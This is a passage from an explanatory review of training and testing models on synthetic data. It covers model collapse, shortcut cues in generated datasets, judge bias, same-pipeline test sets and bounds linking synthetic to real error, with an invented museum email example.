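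Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, drew their subsets at random, and neither of their accuracy curves dropped sharply. They added between 433 and 1,727 generated faces to 1,289 real photographs of patients with ten genetic disorders. One student model's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.2% with 866 generated faces, then stayed about level. The other, which also reads clinical notes, rose from 68.8% to 74.3% and was still improving at the largest size.

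The comparison is loose because the study used a different generator and kept the real photographs in training. The larger sets also gave the students more updates, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same photographs they used for the final scores.

### The size of the student

Two students can also have different curves on the same data. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns documents into questions and answers. For each document, one model writes instructions describing a good question, and a much larger Qwen model follows them. The first model's reward is an estimate of how much the resulting example would help a particular student. The estimate compares the direction of the update the example would make to the student's parameters with the direction that would lower the student's loss on a set of validation questions. The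 closer the two directions, the higher the reward.

Student models were trained on 5,000 to 40,000 of the medical examples. The student with 8 billion parameters improved on most tests up to about 25,000 to 30,000 examples. At 40,000 it gained little more or got slightly worse. The student with 14 billion parameters did best at 40,000 examples on four of the six tests, though it peaked earlier on HealthBench, which assesses answers to health questions.

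The researchers conclude that smaller models saturate sooner. But the 8-billion-parameter student can't simply have run out of capacity to store the data. The examples in their main dataset average about 196 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain roughly 8 million tokens, and the student has about a thousand parameters per token. It may instead be less able to learn from the harder examples, or further training may have damaged abilities it already had. Ren and colleagues' smallest student also gained little from data that helped their largest.

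The number of documents may also matter. The medical part of the pipeline had 26,435 documents, so the smaller student's curve flattened at about one question per document. If the 40,000 examples came from the same documents, many of the later ones were second questions about a text the student had already seen. That can't explain why the larger student kept improving on the same examples, but a smaller student may learn less from a second question.

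One of the four tests, a set of medical exam questions called MedQA, is also not fully independent, because the validation questions that guided the pipeline came from its test portion. It is one of the tests on which the larger student kept improving.

### Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

In these three cases the generator stays the same while the dataset grows. The generator changes if developers train a model on generated text, use that model to generate the next training set, and repeat. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that the rare parts of the original data disappear from the resulting models, an effect they called model collapse.

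Chance alone can cause this by removing rare topics from the training data. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 museum questions, one of which is about a lost object, and reproduces their frequencies perfectly. If it writes 1,000 new questions, the probability that none is about a lost object is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model would then have no such question to learn from and couldn't pass one on. After five rounds, the probability that the topic has disappeared is about 73%. For a topic with ten questions in the original set, it is about 4% after five rounds and 18% after ten.

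*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves a similar result for simple statistical models. The number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Language models can lose rare cases faster than this, because developers often set them to favour likely outputs.

Collapse depends on throwing away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that it no longer occurred when they added each round of generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In the museum's case, the original question about a lost object would be in every training set. That keeps a model from getting much worse, but a developer wants more data to make it better. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues from theory that accumulating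 data this way can't improve a model from one round to the next.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested whether it does in practice. They fine-tuned five small models in five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and the researchers added 500 of them to the human-written training set. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, checked and corrected the answers. The next model was a fresh copy of the original, fine-tuned on everything collected so far. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and other academic questions:

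| Student | Before fine-tuning | Human data only | Plus questions from a standard prompt (Self-Instruct) | Plus questions aimed at weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

All five students scored lower when trained on the human data plus 2,500 questions generated with the standard prompt than on the human data alone, even though a stronger model had checked the answers. A second simple method of generating questions also left all five below their human-only scores. The drops are consistent but all under one point.

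Luo and colleagues then looked at which skills had changed. They used a method from educational testing that estimates which skills a student has from their right and wrong answers. It assumes that a student who has mastered every skill a question needs answers it correctly 90% of the time, and any other student 10% of the time. After training on its own questions, Llama-3-8B got better at school mathematics problems about money and data, where it was already fairly strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. The skill estimates are rough, since a language model decided which skills each question needs. But the pattern makes sense, because a model that writes its own questions will tend to write the kind it already handles well.

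The researchers' method, in the last column, prompts for questions about the weak skills, makes the wording less predictable, and keeps questions on which the model's own answers disagree moderately. It beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points, and in a longer run one student kept improving for nine rounds, with smaller gains each time. When the researchers stopped targeting weak skills, the average for Llama-3-8B fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below where it had started.

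Most of the datasets described so far come from a single round of generation by a strong model that doesn't train on its own output, so a rare case missing from one batch can still turn up in the next. After collapse, a rare case that has been lost won't reappear, however much is sampled. Real seed documents also add variety that the generator might not produce unprompted.

Even a single round of labels can lose rare cases. Lu and Smith used only one round, and they describe their students' failures on rare categories as a mild form of model collapse.

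Such losses matter most on out-of-distribution tests. Suppose a student answers 90% of common questions correctly, and 60% of rare ones if its training data included some but only 10% if it didn't. When rare questions make up 1% of a test, losing the rare training examples lowers the score from 89.7% to 89.2%, which few experiments could detect. When rare questions make up 30%, the score falls from 81% to 66%. A curve on an ordinary test can therefore look flat while the student's score on a shifted test is falling.

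Reporting each category separately makes this visible, and Liao and colleagues did so for their ten disorders. When they added all the generated faces, the student model that takes clinical notes as input gained 5.5 points in overall accuracy, improving on seven disorders and getting worse on three. Their other student model gained 17.5 points on the disorder with the fewest training photographs, so generated data can also help with rare cases when researchers deliberately generate more of them. That gain amounts to only about three patients, because the test set had 19 photographs of the disorder.

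### Telling the causes apart

A flat curve looks much the same whether the cause is bad labels, a small student or a source with nothing new to offer. A different experiment can test for each cause:

| Cause | What the curve may look like | Extra experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic label errors | Levels off early, with the same categories failing each time | Have people relabel one of the larger training sets and retrain | The score rises clearly |
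| Ranked examples | Climbs to a peak, then drops | Shuffle the pool, draw new sets and retrain | The peak disappears |
| Small student | Levels off or dips | Train a larger student on the same sets | Its curve keeps rising |
| Lost rare cases | Average hardly moves, or slips as later rounds of generated data come in | Swap some generated examples for real ones, keep the total the same and score the rare cases separately | Scores on the rare cases recover |

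It makes sense to start by retraining the student on the largest set with fewer passes. If that removes the drop, the student was probably overfitting, as the database model did when it was trained on billions of tokens from a handful of databases. Shuffling is the next easiest check because it needs no new data. Relabelling usually takes the most work, but a few hundred hand-checked examples are often enough to show whether the generator keeps making the same mistake.

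The causes can also overlap. A larger student will copy a systematic labelling error too, so if the larger student's curve is also flat, student size is probably not the main problem. The first three experiments would change little for the invented museum student, whose score on real emails stuck at 38%, because its pipeline never produced a question with missing facts.

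## Why does a test set built like the training set overstate the gain?

In the invented museum case, a student trained on 100,000 examples correctly answered 80% of new questions from the pipeline that generated its training data, but only 37% of real emails. A test set can have no examples in common with the training set and still resemble it in ways that may let the student score well without the skill the test was meant to measure.

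### What the two sets can share

| Shared part | How it could help the museum student |
|---|---|
| Seed documents | It remembers from training that this museum charges 15 euros a day, so it needn't find the fee in the handbook. |
| Generator | The generator wrongly applies the cap to category A. The student copies the mistake, and the answer key contains it too. |
| Prompt template | Every question combines two rules, so the student always looks for a second one. |
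| List of topics | Every document is about lending or hiring, so the student never has to work out what kind of document it has. |
| Filter | Every question supplies the facts it needs, so the student never has to ask for a missing date. |
| Judge | The student has picked up a style of answer that the judge model favours. |

A model can lower its training loss by learning any pattern that predicts the target output, including one that exists only in the pipeline that generated the data. Such patterns are easier to learn from generated text because it varies less. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that texts by language models resemble one another more closely than human texts do. A student model that has seen a few thousand generated texts can therefore predict fairly well what the next one will look like.

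In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured how much the generator and the prompt can reveal about the answer. They used natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, a large human-written dataset, and built a training set of about 134,000 pairs from each model's output. Then they trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence. The task requires both sentences, and guessing is right about a third of the time.

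The best such classifier scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the generated datasets. Phrases like "swimming in a pool" help explain the difference. GPT-4 used that phrase more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its sentences with the word "swimming" were contradictions. A classifier with a vocabulary of only ten words scored above 60% on each generated dataset but barely beat guessing on SNLI. Some of the clues probably came from the prompt. In Llama's data, "someone" and "catch" nearly always appeared in sentences labelled "neither", and the prompt's example of such a sentence contains both words.

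Using a different generator for the test left many of these clues in place. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI. The classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on SNLI's own. These figures show how much a student could gain from the shortcut, but they don't measure how much it does gain. Proebsting and Poliak point out that models trained on both sentences still use the first one.

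The problem predates generated data. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan, Adam Poliak and their respective colleagues showed that classifiers could do far better than chance on human-written inference datasets when given only the second sentence of each pair. The clues that made this possible became known as annotation artefacts.

A judge model can favour a student trained on its own answers, even when the test questions come from elsewhere. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students in pairs on two public benchmarks. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. For example, if the GPT-4o student won 60% of comparisons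 when GPT-4o judged and 40% when Gemini judged, and the Gemini student did the reverse, the score would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than the average of 50%.

On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 29% with a 7-billion-parameter student and 37% with a 14-billion-parameter one. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias depends on the pair of judges. The main experiment included no human verdicts, so it shows that the judges disagree but not which one is closer to the truth. The bias also grew with the share of generated data in the training set. In a further comparison of model sizes, the smallest students showed the most bias. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn surface features such as formatting.

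Testing a judge on generated answers can also overstate its reliability. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 67.6% of mathematics solutions written by language models, but to only 37.7% of solutions written by real students.

### A phrase that gives the answer away

Suppose the museum wants a classifier that picks out emails reporting damage to a borrowed object. Its generator writes equal numbers of damage reports and other emails. It puts "I regret to inform you" in 95% of the damage reports and 5% of the rest. A classifier that checks only for this phrase has an accuracy of

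½ × 0.95 + ½ × (1 − 0.05) = 0.95

The model will score 95% on every balanced test from this pipeline, even if the new emails are about theatre costumes instead of maps. A larger test will only make the 95% look more certain.

In real emails the phrase has no connection with damage. If a share h of damage reports contain it, so does a share h of the other emails, and the accuracy is

½ × h + ½ × (1 − h) = 0.5

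The classifier is no better than a coin toss, however common the phrase is.

Its data-size curve still looks healthy. Suppose the student considers 1,000 phrases and picks the one that best matches the labels in its training set. The other 999 turn up at random in half of all emails. With five training emails, about 31 useless phrases match every label by luck, so the student usually picks one of those. As the training set grows, these coincidences die out. Here is the expected accuracy, averaged over many training sets:

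| Training emails | New generated emails (%) | Real emails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 50 |
| 10 | 68 | 50 |
| 20 | 92 | 50 |
| 40 | 95 | 50 |

Real classifiers weigh many words at once and usually need more examples, but they can fail in the same way. The scores in the middle column rise with every doubling and then level off near a high value, as they would if the student were learning to recognise damage.

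Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found this problem in a widely used collection of true and fake news articles written by people, so it isn't specific to generated text. All the true articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Classifiers trained on the collection routinely reach an F1 of around 0.99 on held-out articles.

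Verma removed the agency's name, the subject labels and the duplicate articles, and the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most telling words as well lowered it only to 0.93. The shortcut was the news agency's whole house style, so a list of banned words could not have removed it. The cleaned data also produced a smooth size curve, rising from 0.68 with 135 articles to 0.93 with 543 and 0.98 with about 27,000.

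Verma then tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate set of political statements checked by journalists. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and all were less accurate than always answering "true". LIAR's statements are about 18 words long, so part of the drop may come from the change in length. But performance also fell on topics within the news collection that were held out of training, especially for DistilBERT, the strongest model. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics and 0.26 on the new topics. Verma attributes much of that drop to a badly placed decision threshold, a problem that was not apparent from the score on the training topics.

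### Thirteen image generators

Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who found that newer image generators made worse training pictures, also tested each student on pictures from its own generator. They picked 200 ImageNet categories at random and had each of thirteen open generators, released between 2022 and 2025, draw 500 pictures per category. The prompt was just the category's name. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set of 100,000 pictures. Then they tested it on 10,000 real ImageNet photographs and on an equally large set of new pictures from the same generator:

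| Generator | Year | Real photographs (% correct) | Own generator's pictures (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
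| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 15.0 | 97.6 |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1 | 97.3 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1 | 94.4 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

A student trained on 100,000 real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test. The decline over time isn't steady, since two of the 2024 generators beat every generator from 2023. The Turbo versions, which generate an image in four steps instead of 50, were the worst of their years.

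The two columns of scores are in nearly opposite order (a rank correlation of about −0.77). A developer who chose a generator by the last column would pick SDXL Turbo, whose student gets nine in ten real photographs wrong. The same pattern appeared in object detection. On a standard 0-to-100 measure, the detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures scored 11.9 on real photographs and 25.5 on its own generator's pictures. The one trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 3.1 on real photographs and 69.5 on its own generator's.

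Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of images that newer generators produce. For the prompt "goldfish", a newer model tends to repeatedly generate a sharp, centred fish against a plain or blurred background. These pictures are easy to tell apart from equally typical pictures of a teapot, so the student scores well on them without learning to recognise a goldfish in a cluttered or badly lit photograph.

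Two measurements support this explanation. The first uses density, which counts how many generated pictures fall close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real photographs that have a generated picture nearby. Many of the worst generators had high density and low coverage, so their pictures crowded around a small part of the real range. The second tests whether a student trained on real photographs can recognise generated pictures. The student recognised them well, even when they came from generators whose own students failed on real photographs. The individual pictures were therefore realistic enough to recognise, and the weakness lay in the set as a whole.

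Detailed prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers had GPT-4.1 nano describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and gave those descriptions to the generators. Coverage rose and students did better on real photographs, with the largest changes for generators that had done badly when given only category names. But this method needs a real photograph for every caption, and people training only on generated pictures usually don't have them.

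The captions also did little for fine texture. To test this, the researchers trained one classifier on patches of 9 by 9 pixels to isolate texture and another on depth maps to isolate shape. Students trained on generated images came much closer to those trained on real ones with depth maps than with patches. A generator loses some fine detail when it compresses images, but passing the real photographs through the same compression lowered accuracy only from 73% to about 70%.

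The experiment covers only open generators and 200 categories, and its main results use the simplest possible prompts. It does reflect how developers often work, since the researchers used generated pictures to choose each student's best checkpoint. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) points out that selection using only synthetic data can't detect poor performance on real data.

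### Is a new seed source "unseen" data?

Papers on text often test a student on data they call unseen, and it is worth checking how that data was built. In *DeepPrep*, Fan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn messy tables into a clean table that fits a description, using a chain of operations such as removing duplicates or joining two tables. They report that students trained on their generated dataset, Synth-Spider, were more accurate on "unseen tasks" than students trained on Parrot, an existing public dataset. The difference was 37.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter student and 29.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

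The same pipeline produced the training set and Synth-Bird, the source of the unseen tasks. It starts from a benchmark of database questions with known queries, which was Spider for the training set and Bird for the test set. It runs a query to get the target table, has a language model describe that table, and translates the query into a chain of operations. Then it damages the source tables by running cleaning steps in reverse, for example by rewriting uniform dates in mixed formats.

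Synth-Bird therefore has new databases and new queries, but it uses the same 31 operations, style of description and kinds of damage as the training set. In the museum example, it corresponds to questions about a theatre's costume-hire rules generated by the museum's own pipeline.

The comparison also favours the student trained on Synth-Spider. Parrot's chains have at most eight operations of 17 types, while Synth-Bird's have up to 25. The researchers attribute the 37-point gap to Synth-Spider's longer chains. The gap is good evidence that Synth-Spider prepares a student for long chains of this kind, which would matter if real table-cleaning jobs need them, but it doesn't show that Synth-Spider is better training data in general. Showing that would also require both students' scores on Parrot's test, and the paper reports only the score of the student trained on Synth-Spider.

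That score is the more useful result. These are the accuracies for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with the best method that used the same model without further training:

| Test | Shared with Synth-Spider | Without training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-Spider, held-out part | Seed benchmark and pipeline | 45.5 | 67.2 | 21.7 |
| Synth-Bird | Pipeline | 29.5 | 54.1 | 24.6 |
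| Parrot | Neither | 30.8 | 40.4 | 9.6 |

Changing the seed benchmark didn't shrink the gain, but changing the pipeline cut it by more than half. A gain of 9.6 points on 1,365 tasks is too large to be noise, so the student learned something that transfers. Parrot isn't a fully independent test, because Fan and colleagues had a language model write its task descriptions. The gains also include the effect of DeepPrep's search method, which the untrained model didn't use.

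### Grading answers and catching malware

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation as Reality?*, tested one student model on both generated and real answers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text model, to pick the best of five answers to a science question. The training set contained about 322,500 questions, with answers, that GPT-3.5 wrote from Wikipedia.

Their first test had 200 questions from a public competition. Other people had built it, but they had also used GPT-3.5 to write questions from Wikipedia. The student put the best answer first for 178 of the 200 questions, or 89%.

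For the second test, the researchers recruited 60 university students, split them into groups of five and had each group answer ten questions. Three science teachers ranked the answers. DeBERTa agreed with the teachers' first choice in 53 of 120 cases, or 44%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, agreed in 49. A difference of four cases in 120 is too small to show which grader is better.

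The researchers attribute the drop to the generated data lacking the noise and bias of real data, but the task had also changed. Each generated question came with one right answer and four wrong ones, while the real students often all gave roughly right answers. For example, when asked "What are redox reactions?", all five students in one group mentioned electron transfer or a change in valence, and the teachers had to decide which had explained it best. Neither the training data nor the first test required choosing the best of several roughly right answers.

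Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, generated records of malicious phone apps. Each record lists an app's permissions and system calls as numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 50 real records for each of two malware families and 150 for a third, and had it write more. Then they trained five types of classifier on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, and measured the share of real malware that each one caught:

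| Malware family | Trained on real malware | Trained on generated malware |
|---|---|---|
| BankBot, which steals banking logins | 99–100% | 18–48% |
| Locker, which locks the phone for ransom | 97–99% | 1–18% |
| Airpush, which pushes adverts or sends hidden text messages | 96–98% | 61–79% |

The harmless apps were real in both cases. A classifier trained on generated malware and real harmless apps can therefore learn to recognise generated records instead of malware. It would then classify real malware as harmless because it is real. The results fit this explanation, since the classifiers rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the malware in two of the three families. The researchers didn't test on new generated malware, where recognising generated records would probably have given scores near 100%.

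Classifiers trained on real and generated malware together reached over 96% accuracy. But the test set came from the same mixture, in which about 23% of the BankBot records were generated, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on real malware alone.

Some of the failures look easier to repair than others. One BankBot classifier caught only 39% of the real malware, but its AUROC was 0.98, so it ranked malicious apps above harmless ones almost perfectly. Only its threshold was wrong, and a few real samples could correct that. For Locker, the AUROC ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, so moving the threshold would help little. The better result for Airpush may come from more fine-tuning records, more training passes or the family itself. The researchers changed the first two together, and say that the families aren't directly comparable.

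### When a same-pipeline test is good enough

A test set from the same pipeline as the training set is a fair check that training worked, because a student that has only memorised its data will score poorly on it. Most of the students that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained scored above 90% on test images from their own generator, so the researchers could rule out poor training as the cause of the low scores on real photographs.

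*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim for its own test, in which systems extract facts from generated documents. It argues that a system that fails the test will also fail on real documents, but that passing does not guarantee success on them.

Generated tests can also rank models well. *SciCoQA* (2026) asks models to find real and generated disagreements between scientific papers and their code. Across models, scores on the two kinds had a correlation of 0.94. *SciCoQA* recommends using the generated items to compare models and the real ones to measure how good a model is.

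Other studies found weaker agreement. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on generated and human-written benchmarks when several models wrote the generated questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared systems that look up documents before they answer. The systems mostly ranked in a similar order on human-written and generated questions, though the two orders were almost unrelated on one measure. The systems consistently scored lower on the human-written questions.

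These studies were designed to rank models, not to test students trained on the pipeline that made the questions. That probably explains much of the contrast with the image students, whom the two sets of scores ranked in opposite orders. A generated test can be a reasonable way to evaluate a model, but a poor one if the model has trained on data from the same pipeline.

Sometimes developers have no alternative to a test set from the same pipeline as the training data. A museum that hasn't opened its lending desk has no emails to test on, and a new malware family may have only a handful of known samples. Developers can then use the same-pipeline score to check whether the student has learned the patterns in the generated data, but they will have to wait for real cases to find out how much of that learning helps on them.

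## Can results on synthetic data ever guarantee results on real data?

They can, but only under conditions that nobody can confirm from synthetic data alone. Leroy Odunlami, Tobias Riedlinger and Hanno Gottschalk work out those conditions for a student model that chooses between two labels in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*

The researchers treat real inputs as draws from a distribution P and generated inputs as draws from a distribution Q. They assume that a given input has the same chance of the label "yes" whichever process produced it. This assumption is generous because it excludes generators that get answers wrong, like the one that always applied the cap to category A, so any failure that remains comes from the choice of inputs. The student's excess error is the difference between its error rate and that of the best possible classifier, which always picks the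 more probable label.

Suppose a student model classifies emails to the museum by whether they report damage, and 20% of real emails are one-liners such as "corner's torn, sorry".

### When the generator covers every real input

Suppose first that 1% of the generated emails are one-liners. Real emails are then 20 times as likely to be one-liners as generated ones, and slightly less likely to be long (80% against 99%). The ratio between the two probabilities, called the density ratio, never exceeds 20. A student that gets 0.5% of generated emails wrong might make all its mistakes on one-liners, which would mean getting half of them wrong. Its error on real emails would then be half of 20%, or 10%. In general,

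real error ≤ C × synthetic error

where C is the largest density ratio.

If C is finite, the usual guarantees of learning theory carry over from synthetic to real data. With high probability, the student's excess error on real data is at most a constant times

√(C · (a + b/√n))

Here n is the number of synthetic examples, a measures how badly the best model in the student's family fits the labelling rule, and b depends on how flexible the family is. The bound falls with n at the same rate as for training on real data, but it starts higher. If a is zero and C = 20, a student would need 400 times as many synthetic examples as real ones to reach the same bound. This is a worst-case figure, and most students need far fewer.

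When the ratio has no upper limit but is very large only for rare inputs, a weaker guarantee still holds. In one version, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples instead of 16 times as many.

The researchers tested the covered case with points on a plane. The real points lay in a ring, and the synthetic points filled a disk that contained the ring. They trained 100 small networks on each kind of data and tested them all on real points. The median error fell at a similar rate for both, slightly faster for the networks trained on real points. But with small training sets, the networks trained on synthetic points varied much more from run to run, because a small synthetic set can have few or no points in the ring by chance. If the ring took up a tenth of the disk, 20 synthetic points would all miss it 12% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using many more synthetic examples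 than the number of real ones needed.

It is hard to show that a generator covers every real input. Some image generators, such as variational autoencoders (VAEs), turn a short list of random numbers into a picture with many thousands of pixel values. Their pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures, and many real photographs probably lie off it. Diffusion models may give every picture some probability, but the guarantee is of little use if that probability is tiny. If the museum's generator wrote a one-liner once in a billion emails, C would be 200 million, and the guarantee would still hold but be too weak to be useful at any realistic dataset size.

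### When some real inputs never appear

Now suppose the generator never writes one-liners. In Guo and colleagues' coverage model, one-liners are then a feature with probability zero, so no amount of sampling will produce them. The Berlin theorem concerns what a synthetic test can reveal about a student trained on this generator's data.

Suppose a classifier handles long emails as well as possible but mislabels every one-liner. If the generated emails include no one-liners, it does exactly as well on them as the best possible classifier, yet its error on real emails can be 20 percentage points higher. The theorem shows that if a family of models is flexible enough to come close to this classifier, some setting of the parameters gives nearly the best possible results on Q and nearly the worst possible results on the real inputs that Q misses. Neither more synthetic training data nor a larger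 synthetic test can rule out that setting. If Q misses every real input and perfect classification is possible, the student's real error can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such parameters. A student's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data depends on its architecture, starting parameters and training algorithm. Researchers call the resulting tendencies inductive bias.

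A second experiment on the plane shows how much can depend on luck. The real and synthetic points started in the same disk, split by a straight line into two halves with different typical labels. The researchers gradually moved the synthetic disk away. When they moved it across the dividing line, one label vanished from the training data, and the error on real points rose almost in a single step to the level of guessing. At a shift of 0.225, some networks still matched the best possible classifier, while others already did no better than guessing. When they moved the disk along the line, both labels stayed equally common, and the median network did much better than guessing even after the disks no longer overlapped, although results still varied widely.

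The museum's generated emails include no one-liners, and they would look the same whether or not a student trained on them could handle one-liners. The student may do well if the word "torn" means damage in short emails as well as long ones, but it probably won't if people who write one-liners mostly leave out what happened ("so sorry about the map!").

### Close together without overlapping

Even a very realistic generator might not avoid the problem. Realism is often measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other. This distance can be tiny even when the two distributions have no inputs in common.

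For example, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" above 0.5. The generator produces only even thousandths (0.000, 0.002 and so on), while real inputs are only odd thousandths. Moving each generated number by 0.001 gives the real distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. But a flexible classifier can be right on every generated number and wrong on every real one. A finer grid can make the distance as small as we like, and the same failure is still possible. Images could behave similarly if each generated picture carried a faint trace of its generator that no real photograph has.

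No classifier's error rates on real and generated data can differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) uses this limit. If the generator never writes one-liners but otherwise matches reality, the distance is 0.2, because one-liners make up 20% of real data and none of the generated data. In the example of the thousandths, the distance is 1, its maximum, so the limit rules out no difference in error rates.

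Nobody can calculate the total variation distance between real photographs and a generator's output. Kua and Song instead measure each of their trained classifiers' error on real test images and on about 5,000 fresh generated ones, and use the largest gap as a lower bound on the distance. By the same reasoning, the 88-point gap that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found for Qwen-Image's student implies a distance of at least about 0.88 between that generator's pictures and real photographs. The method can show that two distributions are far apart but not that they are close, because an untried classifier might show a larger gap.

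### Limiting how sharply the answer can change

The adversarial classifiers in these examples all have to change their output abruptly between neighbouring inputs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* shows that a guarantee is possible again if the student can't do this.

Let f(x) be the student's score for input x, which is positive when it answers "yes" and larger when it is more confident. (Formally, it is the logarithm of the odds the student gives to "yes".) Let f*(x) be the same quantity for the true labelling rule. Suppose the student's score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and the true one by at most L*. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Around every synthetic input x that the student gets right, there is then a safe radius

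r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L , |f*(x)| / L* )

If the student's score at x is 3 and L is 2, the score can't reach zero within a distance of 1.5, so the student's answer stays the same within that distance. If the true score is 2 and L* is 1, the true answer stays the same within a distance of 2. The student is therefore right about every input within 1.5 of x. Its excess error on real data is at most the share of real inputs that lie outside all such regions around the synthetic inputs, even if no real input matches a synthetic one.

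Under this condition, the Wasserstein distance W becomes useful again. A second version of the bound replaces the density ratio with L·W, where L now also accounts for how sharply the true labels change. In the example of the thousandths, if a classifier is confidently right at one point and confidently wrong at the next, its score must go from 3 to −3 over a distance of 0.001, a slope of 6,000. If the slope were limited to 10, the score could change by only 0.01 between neighbours.

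Lowering L improves one part of the bound but worsens another, because a student with a low L can't follow a labelling rule that changes sharply. Calculating the safe zones for real photographs would also require the true scores, which nobody has.

### A classifier built to fail

The Berlin researchers then tested whether such failures are possible with modern image generators. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs, 1,300 of each of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, and had a vision-language model caption each one. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set from these captions, while HunyuanImage 3.0, which needs much more compute, recreated only 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200.

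They first trained a network to tell real pictures from generated ones. In theory, a perfect detector exists exactly when the two distributions have no inputs in common. Theirs was close to perfect for the generators tested, although many of the generated pictures look photorealistic to people. This suggests that most real photographs lie outside the generators' distributions. A student may still do well on those photographs, because the detector may rely on traces such as fine texture that have nothing to do with whether a picture shows a bear, and a student that ignores those traces would lose nothing.

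Next, they trained a classifier on generated pictures with the correct labels and real pictures with inverted labels (presumably cats labelled as bears and bears as cats). It mislabelled at most 0.5% of the generated pictures, but up to 99.25% of the real ones.

The researchers built this classifier deliberately, using wrongly labelled real pictures that no ordinary training set would contain. They say that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a model. The result shows that a classifier can score near-perfectly on synthetic data and still fail almost completely on real data, but it doesn't show how often that happens. It also adds to the evidence that the two kinds of picture hardly overlap. If they overlapped much, the correct and inverted labels would conflict, and no model could fit both.

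### Ninety ordinary networks

To see what normally happens, the researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images alone. The families ranged from simple multilayer networks to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The researchers chose settings such as depth and width at random, then measured each network's error on held-out generated images and on real ones.

For each generator, a network's error on the generated pictures was strongly and roughly linearly related to its error on real photographs. The relationship was closest for Qwen-Image, where a straight-line fit on one error accounted for 92% of the variation in the other (r² = 0.92). Networks that did better on Qwen-Image's pictures therefore usually did better on real photographs too.

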